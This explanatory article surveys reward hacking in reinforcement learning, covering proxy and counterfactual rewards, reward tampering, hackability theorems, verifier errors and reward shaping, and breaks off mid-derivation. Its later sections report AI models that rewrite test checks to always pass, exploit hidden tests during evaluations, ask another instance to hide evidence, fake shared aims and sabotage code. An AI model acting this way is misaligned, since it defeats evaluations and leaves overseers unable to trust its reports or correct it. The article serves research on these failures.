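# Counterfactual and proxy reward rules, and how learned systems exploit them

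## Reward, proxy and counterfactual: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward for what it did, and changes so that it tends to earn higher rewards. The formula or procedure that assigns the reward is the reward rule. The rule is supposed to stand for the intended outcome, which is what the designer wants achieved, whether or not the rule measures it. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

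Many reward rules base the reward on something other than the outcome alone. A proxy reward uses a measurable stand-in, such as a test score in place of working software. A counterfactual reward depends on what would have happened under some other action, policy or event. For example, a rule might reward improvement over doing nothing. Both can be reasonable choices, because the outcome may be impractical to measure or may mix the system's contribution with luck. But both allow reward hacking, which means raising the total reward under the stated rule in a way that defeats the intended outcome.

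### States, actions and what training strengthens

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the system takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on $s_t$ and $a_t$, and the rule pays a reward $r_t$. The system's way of choosing actions, given what it has observed, is its policy, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ stands for the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward over that episode:

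$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose stock policy earns an expected reward of 0.1 a day forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected return, the discounted sum of these rewards, is $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$.

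The same terms apply to language models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A checking program scores the finished answer.

Training runs the policy, records what it did, and makes the actions that came before a high return more probable. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms, each recorded action changes the policy's adjustable parameters $\theta$ by

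$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and the gradient is the direction that makes action $a_t$ likelier in state $s_t$. A large return pushes the parameters hard in that direction, and a return of zero leaves them alone. (Practical versions first subtract an average return, so that a below-average result makes an action rarer.) The return enters only as a multiplier. The update is therefore the same whether the reward came from good work or from a fault in the rule, and an action that the system never tries gets no direct reinforcement at all.

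### The stated reward and the intended one

Write $R$ for the stated reward function and $R^*$ for the intended one. Every policy then has two expected returns:

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad J_{R^*}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R^*(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The expectation runs over the episodes that the policy produces. Training pushes up $J_R$, while the designer cares about $J_{R^*}$.

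In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) analysed the difference between observed reward, $R$, and true reward, $R^*$. One of their illustrations is a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled in a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets and losing every race. It earned a high observed reward but no true reward. A policy's regret is the true reward it gives up compared with a policy that knew the environment from the start. The paper proves that if nothing limits how the observed reward may differ from the true one, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible. So even a clever learner cannot recover $R^*$ from $R$ alone, and must be given an assumption or another source of information that connects them.

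Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often blend what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help to get it. This is one reason a reward can differ from what people want.

Outside the laboratory, nobody has $R^*$ in written form, so experimenters write one and hide it from the system. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using small text-based grid games. In one game, a short path crosses a hazardous region, and the hidden score penalizes the agent for crossing it even when no supervisor is present. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. The prompts withheld the purpose of the games, so part of such a gap could come from not knowing the task. In a different game, telling one model the goal raised its hidden score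 from −9.06 to 21.96, but another model scored more than twice as high without being told.

### One pump, three rules

Suppose a system services a water pump. On an ordinary day, the pump delivers 100 litres and the gauge on the pipe reads 100. Without the system, the pump would have delivered 60 litres. Three rules could determine the system's reward for that day.

| Rule | Formula | Reward | What the rule takes in | What someone must infer |
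|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | $D$ | 100 | Litres that reach the users | Nothing, if someone measures at the taps |
| Gauge | $M$ | 100 | The reading on the pipe | Nothing to compute the reward; that the reading matches delivery, to trust it |
| Improvement | $D - B$ | 40 | Litres that reach the users | The 60 litres that would have come anyway |

The delivery rule is the closest to the intent and the hardest to run. The gauge rule is a proxy, and on a day like this one it gives the same reward as the delivery rule. Even a thousand ordinary days would therefore not show whether a system had learned to deliver water or to produce a high reading.

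The improvement rule gives a reward of 40 where the others give 100, but this need not change what the system learns. If the system can't influence $B$, subtracting it lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The subtraction also makes the reward less noisy. When a dry spell lowers both $D$ and $B$, the difference barely changes, so the weather has little effect on the reward. These results depend on $B$ being outside the system's control, which is why a sabotaged pump is the standard problem case for such rules.

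### What would have happened

$B$ is the baseline, the hypothetical or reference result that a rule compares with the actual result. To compute a hypothetical baseline, someone has to choose a default policy, which is the behaviour the calculation assumes in place of the actual behaviour. Here the default is to leave the pump alone.

Statisticians express such comparisons in potential outcomes. For one pump on one day, let $Y(1)$ be the litres delivered with service and $Y(0)$ the litres delivered without it. The improvement is $Y(1) - Y(0) = 100 - 60 = 40$. But the day happens only once, so only one of the two outcomes can be measured. If the system services the pump, $Y(0)$ is the counterfactual and can't be measured.

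"Without the system" can also have a weaker meaning, the average result over many days of leaving the pump alone. Suppose a neglected pump gives 60 litres on the half of days when silt blocks the filter and 90 on the other half, when the filter is clear, for an average of 75. With service, the pump always gives 100. A rule that uses the average gives a reward of 25 every day. A rule that uses what the neglected pump would have given on that particular day gives a reward of 40 when there was silt and 10 when there was none. Both rules give the same average reward in the long run, but only the day-by-day rule gives more reward on days when service mattered more.

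Bareinboim and colleagues place the two questions on different layers of a hierarchy they name after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. "What if I do X?" belongs to the layer of interventions, and "What if I had acted differently?" to the layer of counterfactuals. Observation is the layer below both. Their model of a clinic is simple enough to work through at all three layers. A patient's age $U$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Doctors give treatment 0 to patients with $U \geq 0.8$ and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers under treatment 0 if $U < 0.4$, and under treatment 1 only if $U < 0.4 - \Delta$. The example here uses $\Delta = 0.2$.

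- The clinic's records show that nobody on treatment 0 recovered and that 25% of those on treatment 1 did. Treatment 1 looks better, but only because the doctors kept treatment 0 for the oldest patients.
- If everyone took treatment 0, 40% would recover; if everyone took treatment 1, 20% would. Treatment 0 is in fact the better one.
- Now take a patient who had treatment 1 and did not recover. Her $U$ must lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and treatment 0 would have cured her only if it lies below 0.4. The chance of that is $0.2/0.6$, or one third.

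The last answer differs from the 40% average because we use what actually happened to narrow down the hidden facts of the case, then change the action and recalculate the result. This also requires a model of how recovery happens. An experiment that services the pump on randomly chosen days can estimate the average effect of service, but no experiment can check the 60 litres for a day on which service took place. A rule that bases reward on that figure is therefore only as reliable as the model used to calculate it.

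### Gaming the rule and tampering with it

Under the gauge rule, a system could game the reward by pumping 100 litres in a circle past the gauge and back into the well. The gauge would be accurate and the rule would work as written, but nobody would get any water. The system could instead tamper with the reward by holding a magnet to the gauge until it read 100, or by editing the program that turns readings into reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, and treats interference with the reward function and with its inputs as separate problems.

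Their running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds there. Each kind of object has a floor tile that sets whether it counts as plus one or minus one, and the agent can flip the setting by standing on the tile. The policy with the highest observed reward sets both to plus one and then pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area. In a second version, the agent can place fake diamonds over part of its own view. The reward function depends on that view, so the agent gets reward for the fake diamonds.

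The boundary is partly a matter of interpretation. A settings tile is part of the reward function only because the designer regards it that way, while to the agent it is just another square on the floor. Everitt and colleagues accept that nothing in an ordinary Markov decision process marks the difference. They also class fooling the inputs as a special kind of gaming. Earlier writers did not draw this boundary. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a cleaning robot that earns reward for an office free of messes. They classed everything it might do to cheat as reward hacking, whether it switched off its own vision, covered the messes up, or hid from the people who could point out new ones.

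The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues thought that most systems of the day were incapable of serious tampering. Coding models have since made it easy to stage in experiments. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model with write access to its own test function replaced the checks with print statements that always pass. The researchers had granted that access on purpose, so the result is evidence of what a model does with the opportunity, but not of how often opportunities arise. Locking the test file would have stopped this exploit, but it would not fix a test that is too weak. The design principles in the 2021 paper have the same limit, since they remove the incentive to tamper but leave open how to specify a good reward. One of those principles is counterfactual and scores the agent by the reward function that its user would have arrived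 at if a fixed, harmless policy had been acting instead.

### Perfect maximisers and trained policies

Many theorems about reward rules concern an ideal agent, the policy that maximises $J_R$. Everitt and colleagues defined their reinforcement learner this way in 2017, arguing that some practical algorithms converge to the ideal in simple settings. One example is tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate value estimate for every action in every state. A large neural network after a finite amount of training may be far from the maximum, because training strengthened whatever the network was doing when it received reward.

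Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, made this point most forcefully. Convergence proofs require broad exploration, including of ruinous actions, and no real system explores like that. If a robot has earned its reward by putting rubbish in a bin, training has strengthened its rubbish-handling but not a plan to seize the button that delivers reward. On Turner's account, training selects for high reward, but it selects equally for everything that went along with reward, such as reaching the goal, or reaching a red object if the goal was always red.

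Turner limited the claim to a family of algorithms that includes REINFORCE, and he had not yet worked out how it applies to a model that has read much of the internet before its first reward. Others doubted the claim from the start. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a comment that trained policies are probably not pure optimisers of anything, but objected that gradient descent typically searches for policies that get a lot of reward. The essayist Gwern, whose reply prompted *When is reward ever the optimization target*, held that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Rewarded behaviour alone cannot settle the matter. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) observe in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that pursuit of reward, a bundle of context-dependent habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all produce behaviour that training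 favours.

A test therefore has to distinguish between the explanations. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader (the automatic scorer) rewards. The model then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they had said that it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The run had no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied from task to task. Even so, habits alone don't adequately describe a model whose behaviour changes this much with its beliefs about the grader. It is closer to the agent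 in the theorems than Turner's robot is, though sensitivity to the grader still falls short of perfect maximisation.

A proof that the best policy under $R$ defeats the intent establishes that the rule rewards the exploit. To predict that a system will learn the exploit, we also need some reason to think that it will stumble on the exploit or reach it through steps that are themselves rewarded. Clay and colleagues measured how much this matters by rewarding language models only for answers that contained one exact line from a film. A model that already produced the line about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after some 40 training steps without progress. A smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned it. With accurate partial credit for near misses, they argue, training can teach even behaviour that the starting model almost never produces, so an exploit that is out of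 reach at first may become reachable during training.

Proofs of safety also weaken, because a guarantee that the best policy under $R$ is the intended one does not cover suboptimal policies. In the boat-race game of Çağatan and Zhao, GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a single reward tile and collected 9.43 in observed reward, even though a model that went round the course as intended collected 24.07. When the same researchers trained smaller models directly on such games, observed reward rose but hidden reward did not, because the models locked into the first strategy that earned reward before they had found a safer one. Larger models, finer assignment of credit to individual actions and prompts that encouraged exploration did not change this pattern.

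## Paying on a measured stand-in for the goal

The gauge reading in the pump example is a proxy reward. A designer who rewards the system for a high reading does not need the reading to exactly match the water delivered. It would be enough if no change in the system's behaviour could raise the reading while lowering the delivery. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this condition precisely and proves that hardly any proxy meets it.

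### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable if the two rewards rank some two policies in opposite order. With $R$ for the stated reward and $R^*$ for the intended one, this means that there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{R^*}(\pi) > J_{R^*}(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then earns the system more reward but gives the designer less of what the reward was meant to encourage. Ties do not count, so a proxy and the true reward can still be an unhackable pair when the proxy gives equal reward to two policies and the designer prefers one of them.

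The paper's first example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A rule that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. A rule that rewards only the attic is hackable because the robot earns 1 for cleaning just the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

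A rule that gives equal rewards for rooms of unequal value is just as fragile. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same rule is hackable, because choosing the attic and bedroom over the kitchen raises the reward from 1 to 2 but lowers the value to the owner from 3 to 2.5.

The safe cases depend on the fixed list. The result is much more restrictive for the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies the same way, including ties, and a reward is trivial if every policy earns the same amount under it. Skalse and colleagues proved that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent.

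Suppose a broken pump delivers no water until someone repairs it. A full repair sends 100 litres past the gauge and on to the users. A quick repair sends 70 litres past the gauge, but 40 of them leak out further along the pipe before reaching the users.

| Policy | Gauge reading (proxy) | Litres delivered (intended) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | 0 |
| Quick repair | 70 | 30 |
| Full repair | 100 | 100 |
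| Coin toss: full repair or none | 50 on average | 50 on average |

Both rewards rank the first three policies in the same order. But a system can also toss a coin, then do a full repair on heads and nothing on tails. The quick repair has a higher reading than this coin-toss policy (70 against 50) but a lower delivery (30 against 50), so the pair of rewards is hackable.

A quick repair is as good as a 70% chance of a full repair when measured by the gauge, but only as good as a 30% chance when measured by delivery. Any chance between those two, not just the coin toss, therefore ranks below the quick repair on the gauge and above it on delivery. The conflict would disappear only if the two percentages were equal, and they would have to be equal for every other policy too. The gauge and delivery would then rank all policies identically. A proxy therefore cannot be a harmless simplification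 that overlooks some distinctions but never reverses any.

A system that tosses a coin once and sticks to the result needs a memory. The theorem also covers policies without one, which choose afresh in each state. The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum,

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times counting for less. Small changes to a policy can move these frequencies in every direction that the environment allows, so two rewards that are not equivalent come apart somewhere nearby. For the same reason, it does not help to consider only policies that are close to the best proxy return, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. The result lapses for a finite set of policies, such as the robot's fixed lists. There, provided the policies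 differ in what they do, every reward has some non-trivial, non-equivalent partner with which it is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that giving a system a narrow task doesn't rule out reward hacking. If the intended reward includes everything people care about, then a reward for one small job is a proxy for it, and the two rewards form a hackable pair.

A reversal somewhere among all possible policies does not mean that training will produce the policies involved. In the pump example, the full repair is best by either measure, so a system that fully maximised the gauge reading would deliver all the water. The definition also counts harmless reversals. A reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy neglects the dishes but solves climate change, even though training is unlikely to produce such a policy. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict,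 and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a test closer to what designers worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the intended reward rise and fall together. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less intended reward than the base policy. The pump's gauge is not hackable by this test, because the policy that maximises it is the full repair.

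Both definitions derive from Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. In its usual wording, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The law is a rule of thumb, and we can find out how often it holds only through experiments.

### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran such experiments on nine proxies they wrote for four simulated tasks: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained systems on each proxy and scored the results by the intended reward. They sorted the proxies by type of fault, and the traffic task includes an example of each type. The intended reward for traffic favours short commutes and gentle acceleration.

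- **Wrong weights.** The proxy covers the right things in the wrong proportions. For example, it penalises acceleration too lightly and so understates carbon emissions.
- **Wrong concept.** The proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commute time.
- **Wrong scope.** The proxy covers too small an area or too short a period. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push the congestion into local streets.

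Rewarding average speed produced the clearest failure. The learned policy controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp. Average speed went up because the cars already on the highway, which far outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room. But the average commute got longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

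The intended reward fell under five of the nine proxies, and in four of those five cases it fell suddenly as the networks grew. It fell under one of the four proxies with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong concept, and the only one with a wrong scope. These numbers are too small to show which fault is worst. In Riverraid, a proxy that rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible led to good results on the game's own score, because better agents survived longer and passed more checkpoints.

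One of the five failures is open to argument. In the insulin task, the proxy was medical risk. The larger networks reduced it, but they used so much insulin that the treatment cost more. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the intended reward to be the expected cost to a patient with little money, though a doctor might have called it a success.

The experiments also give a reason not to rely on correlation between the proxy and the intended reward. The two were positively correlated in most of the settings, but systems still hacked the proxy. The correlation was somewhat lower after training, but still high. It describes how the two rewards vary together across runs of the same policy, whereas the hacking came from a change to a different policy.

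### Points that can be earned again and again

Game scores are ready-made proxies, and several well-known exploits come from them. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most players take the aim to be finishing quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) how their agent circled a lagoon, timing its laps to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its score was on average 20% above that of human players, and higher than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

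*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories of surprising machine behaviour, many from the researchers involved. One concerns NetHack, a game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Success is so rare that a system rewarded only for success would have nothing to learn from, so designers usually reward the game score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. In a 2021 competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of going down.

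Another story comes from Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped build a set of training battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The rule rewarded agents whenever an enemy lost hit points or shield points. The Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that recover over time. The agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have destroyed, wait for the shields to recover, and then damage the units again.

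In each game, the system could keep earning reward for the same event without getting closer to the goal. CoastRunners might have been a good training task if the targets had not reappeared after being hit. Dharna and colleagues point out that nobody can judge a reward function without also looking at the environment where it is used.

### Automatic checks on language models

People can judge results directly, but they are slow and can be fooled. In one case, judges thought a robot hand had grasped an object when it only appeared to. For mathematics and programming, developers often reward language models using an automatic checker, called a verifier, which compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

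Some wrong answers pass, such as code that works on the tests and fails on other inputs. Training can favour these hacked answers even though they earn the same reward as correct ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when this happens.

They divide answers into correct ($G$), hacked ($H$) and rejected ($N$), and assume that the verifier passes every correct answer. Let $q$ be the share of passing answers that are hacked. For each group, let $s$ be the gradient of the group's log-probability, the direction that makes the group likelier. In an idealised version of training with exact gradients, the hacked share grows if and only if

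$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The term with $q$ is the hack bias. It is never negative, and with the gradients held fixed, it grows with the share of passing answers that are hacks, because more of each update then reinforces hacks. The other term, leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour hacked answers even more.

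Suppose only three answers are possible, one from each group, and each has its own parameter. The leakage is then $-1$ and the hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows exactly when $q$ is above one half. If the model gives the hacked answer 30% of the time, the correct one 20% and the rejected one 50%, both passing answers become more common, but the hacked one gains about twice as fast. In a real network the answers share parameters, so leakage can raise the hacked share from a low starting point or hold it down, and correct answers can become rarer even as the reward rises.

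In simulations with a simple policy, correctness improved when hacks made up 10% of passing answers at the start. At 30%, it improved and then declined, and at 50%, it declined throughout.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that had those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned the full reward. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct, 30% hacked and 40% rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning. On test prompts, 99.4% of the model's answers passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had deliberately weakened the check and planted the hint, so a gap this wide is possible but not necessarily typical.

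Such a gap does not show in the training record, which contains prompts, answers and verdicts and would look the same if every passing answer were correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect hacks from this record alone. Regularisation, which limits how far training moves the model, cannot guarantee a fix either, because it adds no information about correctness. This is a concrete case of Everitt and colleagues' point about corrupted rewards, that someone has to supply information from outside. When Moya and colleagues gave the training process the true labels of a quarter of the passing answers and used them to discourage hacks, correctness reached 95.2%.

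### Reward errors that do no harm, and some that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy with fewer errors is not always better, because the effect of an error depends on what the model already does. A wrong reward for an answer that the model almost never gives has very little effect on the updates. An error is also usually harmless if it leaves the answer's reward below the model's current average, unless that answer is the best one.

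Some errors speed up learning. Suppose the intended reward is 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others. In the simplest case, training raises an answer's parameter at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The model starts by giving the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time, so the average reward is −0.44.

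- Under the intended reward, the rate is $0.01 \times 1.44 \approx 0.014$ for the best answer and $0.30 \times 1.24 \approx 0.37$ for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer pulls ahead about 26 times as fast, and the model settles on it.
- If the proxy pays −1 for the mediocre answer too, the average is −0.98. Only the best answer is now above average, so training moves towards it directly.

In a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients, Shang and colleagues prove that the delay under the accurate reward grows without limit as the best answer becomes rarer at the start of training. They also show that a hackable reward isn't necessarily harmful in this setting. The rule that gives the mediocre answer too little reward is hackable because it ranks that answer below a gamble with a 10% chance of the best answer and a 90% chance of a bad one. Yet a model trained on this rule reaches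 the best answer sooner than one trained on the accurate reward.

Partial credit can also backfire by drawing a model toward mediocre answers. Shang and colleagues gave the language model Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One rule gave a reward of 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and nothing otherwise. When the model was noticeably better at one constraint from the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing rule could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally hard for the model, both rules tended to work. They also found cases where partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing rule failed, which fits Clay and colleagues' argument about credit for near misses.

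These results make it hard to evaluate a proxy on its own. Where no automatic check exists, developers often train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. They usually grade it by how often it ranks a better answer above a worse one. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model to represent the intended reward. The usual accuracy score poorly predicted how much the intended reward improved. A score that ignored errors that were probably harmless was typically a better predictor, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

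### How the scoring of cheating changes a result

An imperfect check also distorts tests of models that have finished training. METR, a nonprofit research group, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

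METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how the scorer treats such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
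|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Scoring the attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do in the intended way. Scoring them as failures leaves open whether it could have done the work properly. Discarding them removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

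METR judged the model's capabilities from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had supplied those scores and had the right to review the post before publication, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

### From hacking to wider misbehaviour

METR's observations of GPT-5.6 Sol and the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included concealment as well as cheating. In some cases the model tried to instruct another instance to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Cheating and concealment could have separate causes, so finding both in one model does not show that learning to cheat leads to worse behaviour.

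MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning to exploit rewards leads to wider misbehaviour in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about possible exploits, through invented documents or prompts, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs. The model learned to use the exploits and also began to misbehave in ways that had never been rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and attempted to sabotage code. Safety training on chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in chat, but the misbehaviour persisted when the model worked as an agent.

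When the researchers framed the exploits as acceptable during training, the model still learned them, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour came less from the exploits themselves than from learning to do something the model had reason to think was forbidden. Because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits, the experiment is evidence of what hacking can lead to, but not of how often models discover hacks unaided.

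A falling rate of detected cheating could mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, because the same monitoring would probably catch more dangerous tendencies. If later models show much less misbehaviour, METR may become more worried, since those models could have learned to evade detection. Testing the finished model could not show which explanation was right without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

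## Paying bonuses for progress and for novelty

A system that almost never reaches its goal has almost nothing to learn from. Suppose a robot must make 20 correct turns in a row to reach a broken pump, with four options at each turn. If it chooses at random, it reaches the pump about once in a trillion episodes.

The designers of NetHack agents faced this problem when they rewarded the game score instead of success. A less drastic solution is to keep the reward for the goal and add small bonuses for getting closer to it or for reaching somewhere new. Engineers call this reward shaping. The bonuses are meant only to speed up learning, but the system learns from the total reward, so a badly chosen bonus can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

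### The bicycle that rode in circles

Repairing the pump earns the robot 10 and ends the episode. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step nearer to the pump, with no bonus or penalty for a step away. If the robot starts three steps away, walking straight to the pump and repairing it earns 13. But the robot can also step forward and back repeatedly, earning 1 per round trip. After 14 round trips it has earned more than 13, and without discounting there is no limit to its total reward.

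Discounting caps the total reward but doesn't necessarily remove the fault. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the straight walk earns about 12.8, while going back and forth forever earns $1/(1-0.99^2)$, or about 50.3.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they trained a system to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments they rewarded the system for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Part of every circle leads towards the goal, so the system earned more reward on every lap, much as the CoastRunners agent did each time the targets reappeared.

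The natural fix is to subtract as much reward for a step away from the goal as the rule adds for a step toward it. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this idea into a general theorem and traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that lack the form the theorem requires.

### Potential-based shaping

The designer first gives every state $s$ a fixed score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

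$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The term "potential" comes from physics, and *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) works out the connection formally. A hiker who returns to her starting point has gained no height, whichever path she took. Similarly, when there is no discounting, the bonuses add up to zero if the system returns to the state it started from.

To see what happens with discounting, add up the bonuses over an episode of $T$ steps:

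$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. If the final potential is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The same holds for an endless episode with $\gamma < 1$ and bounded potentials, because $\gamma^T$ goes to zero. The system's actions don't affect where it starts, so the bonuses change every policy's expected return by the same constant and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

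Now suppose the robot's potential is minus its distance from the pump. Without discounting, a step toward the pump adds 1 to the reward and a step away subtracts 1, so a round trip adds zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the amounts are less tidy but the result is the same.

| Behaviour from three steps away | Bonus at each step | Discounted total of bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the pump | 1.2, 1.1, 1 | 3 |
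| Go back and forth forever | 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, −0.7, … | 3 |

Here a single round trip does earn a little, $1.2 - 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.57$, but the robot has no reason to delay, since walking straight there earns the same total bonus of 3 plus the reward for the repair. The cancellation depends on using the same $\gamma$ in the bonus as in the return. If the designer left $\gamma$ out of the bonus, the step forward would earn 1 and the step back would lose only 0.9 after discounting, so each round trip would produce a small net gain that no later bonus cancels.

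The proof that Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, walks through gives the result for each state separately. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest expected return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

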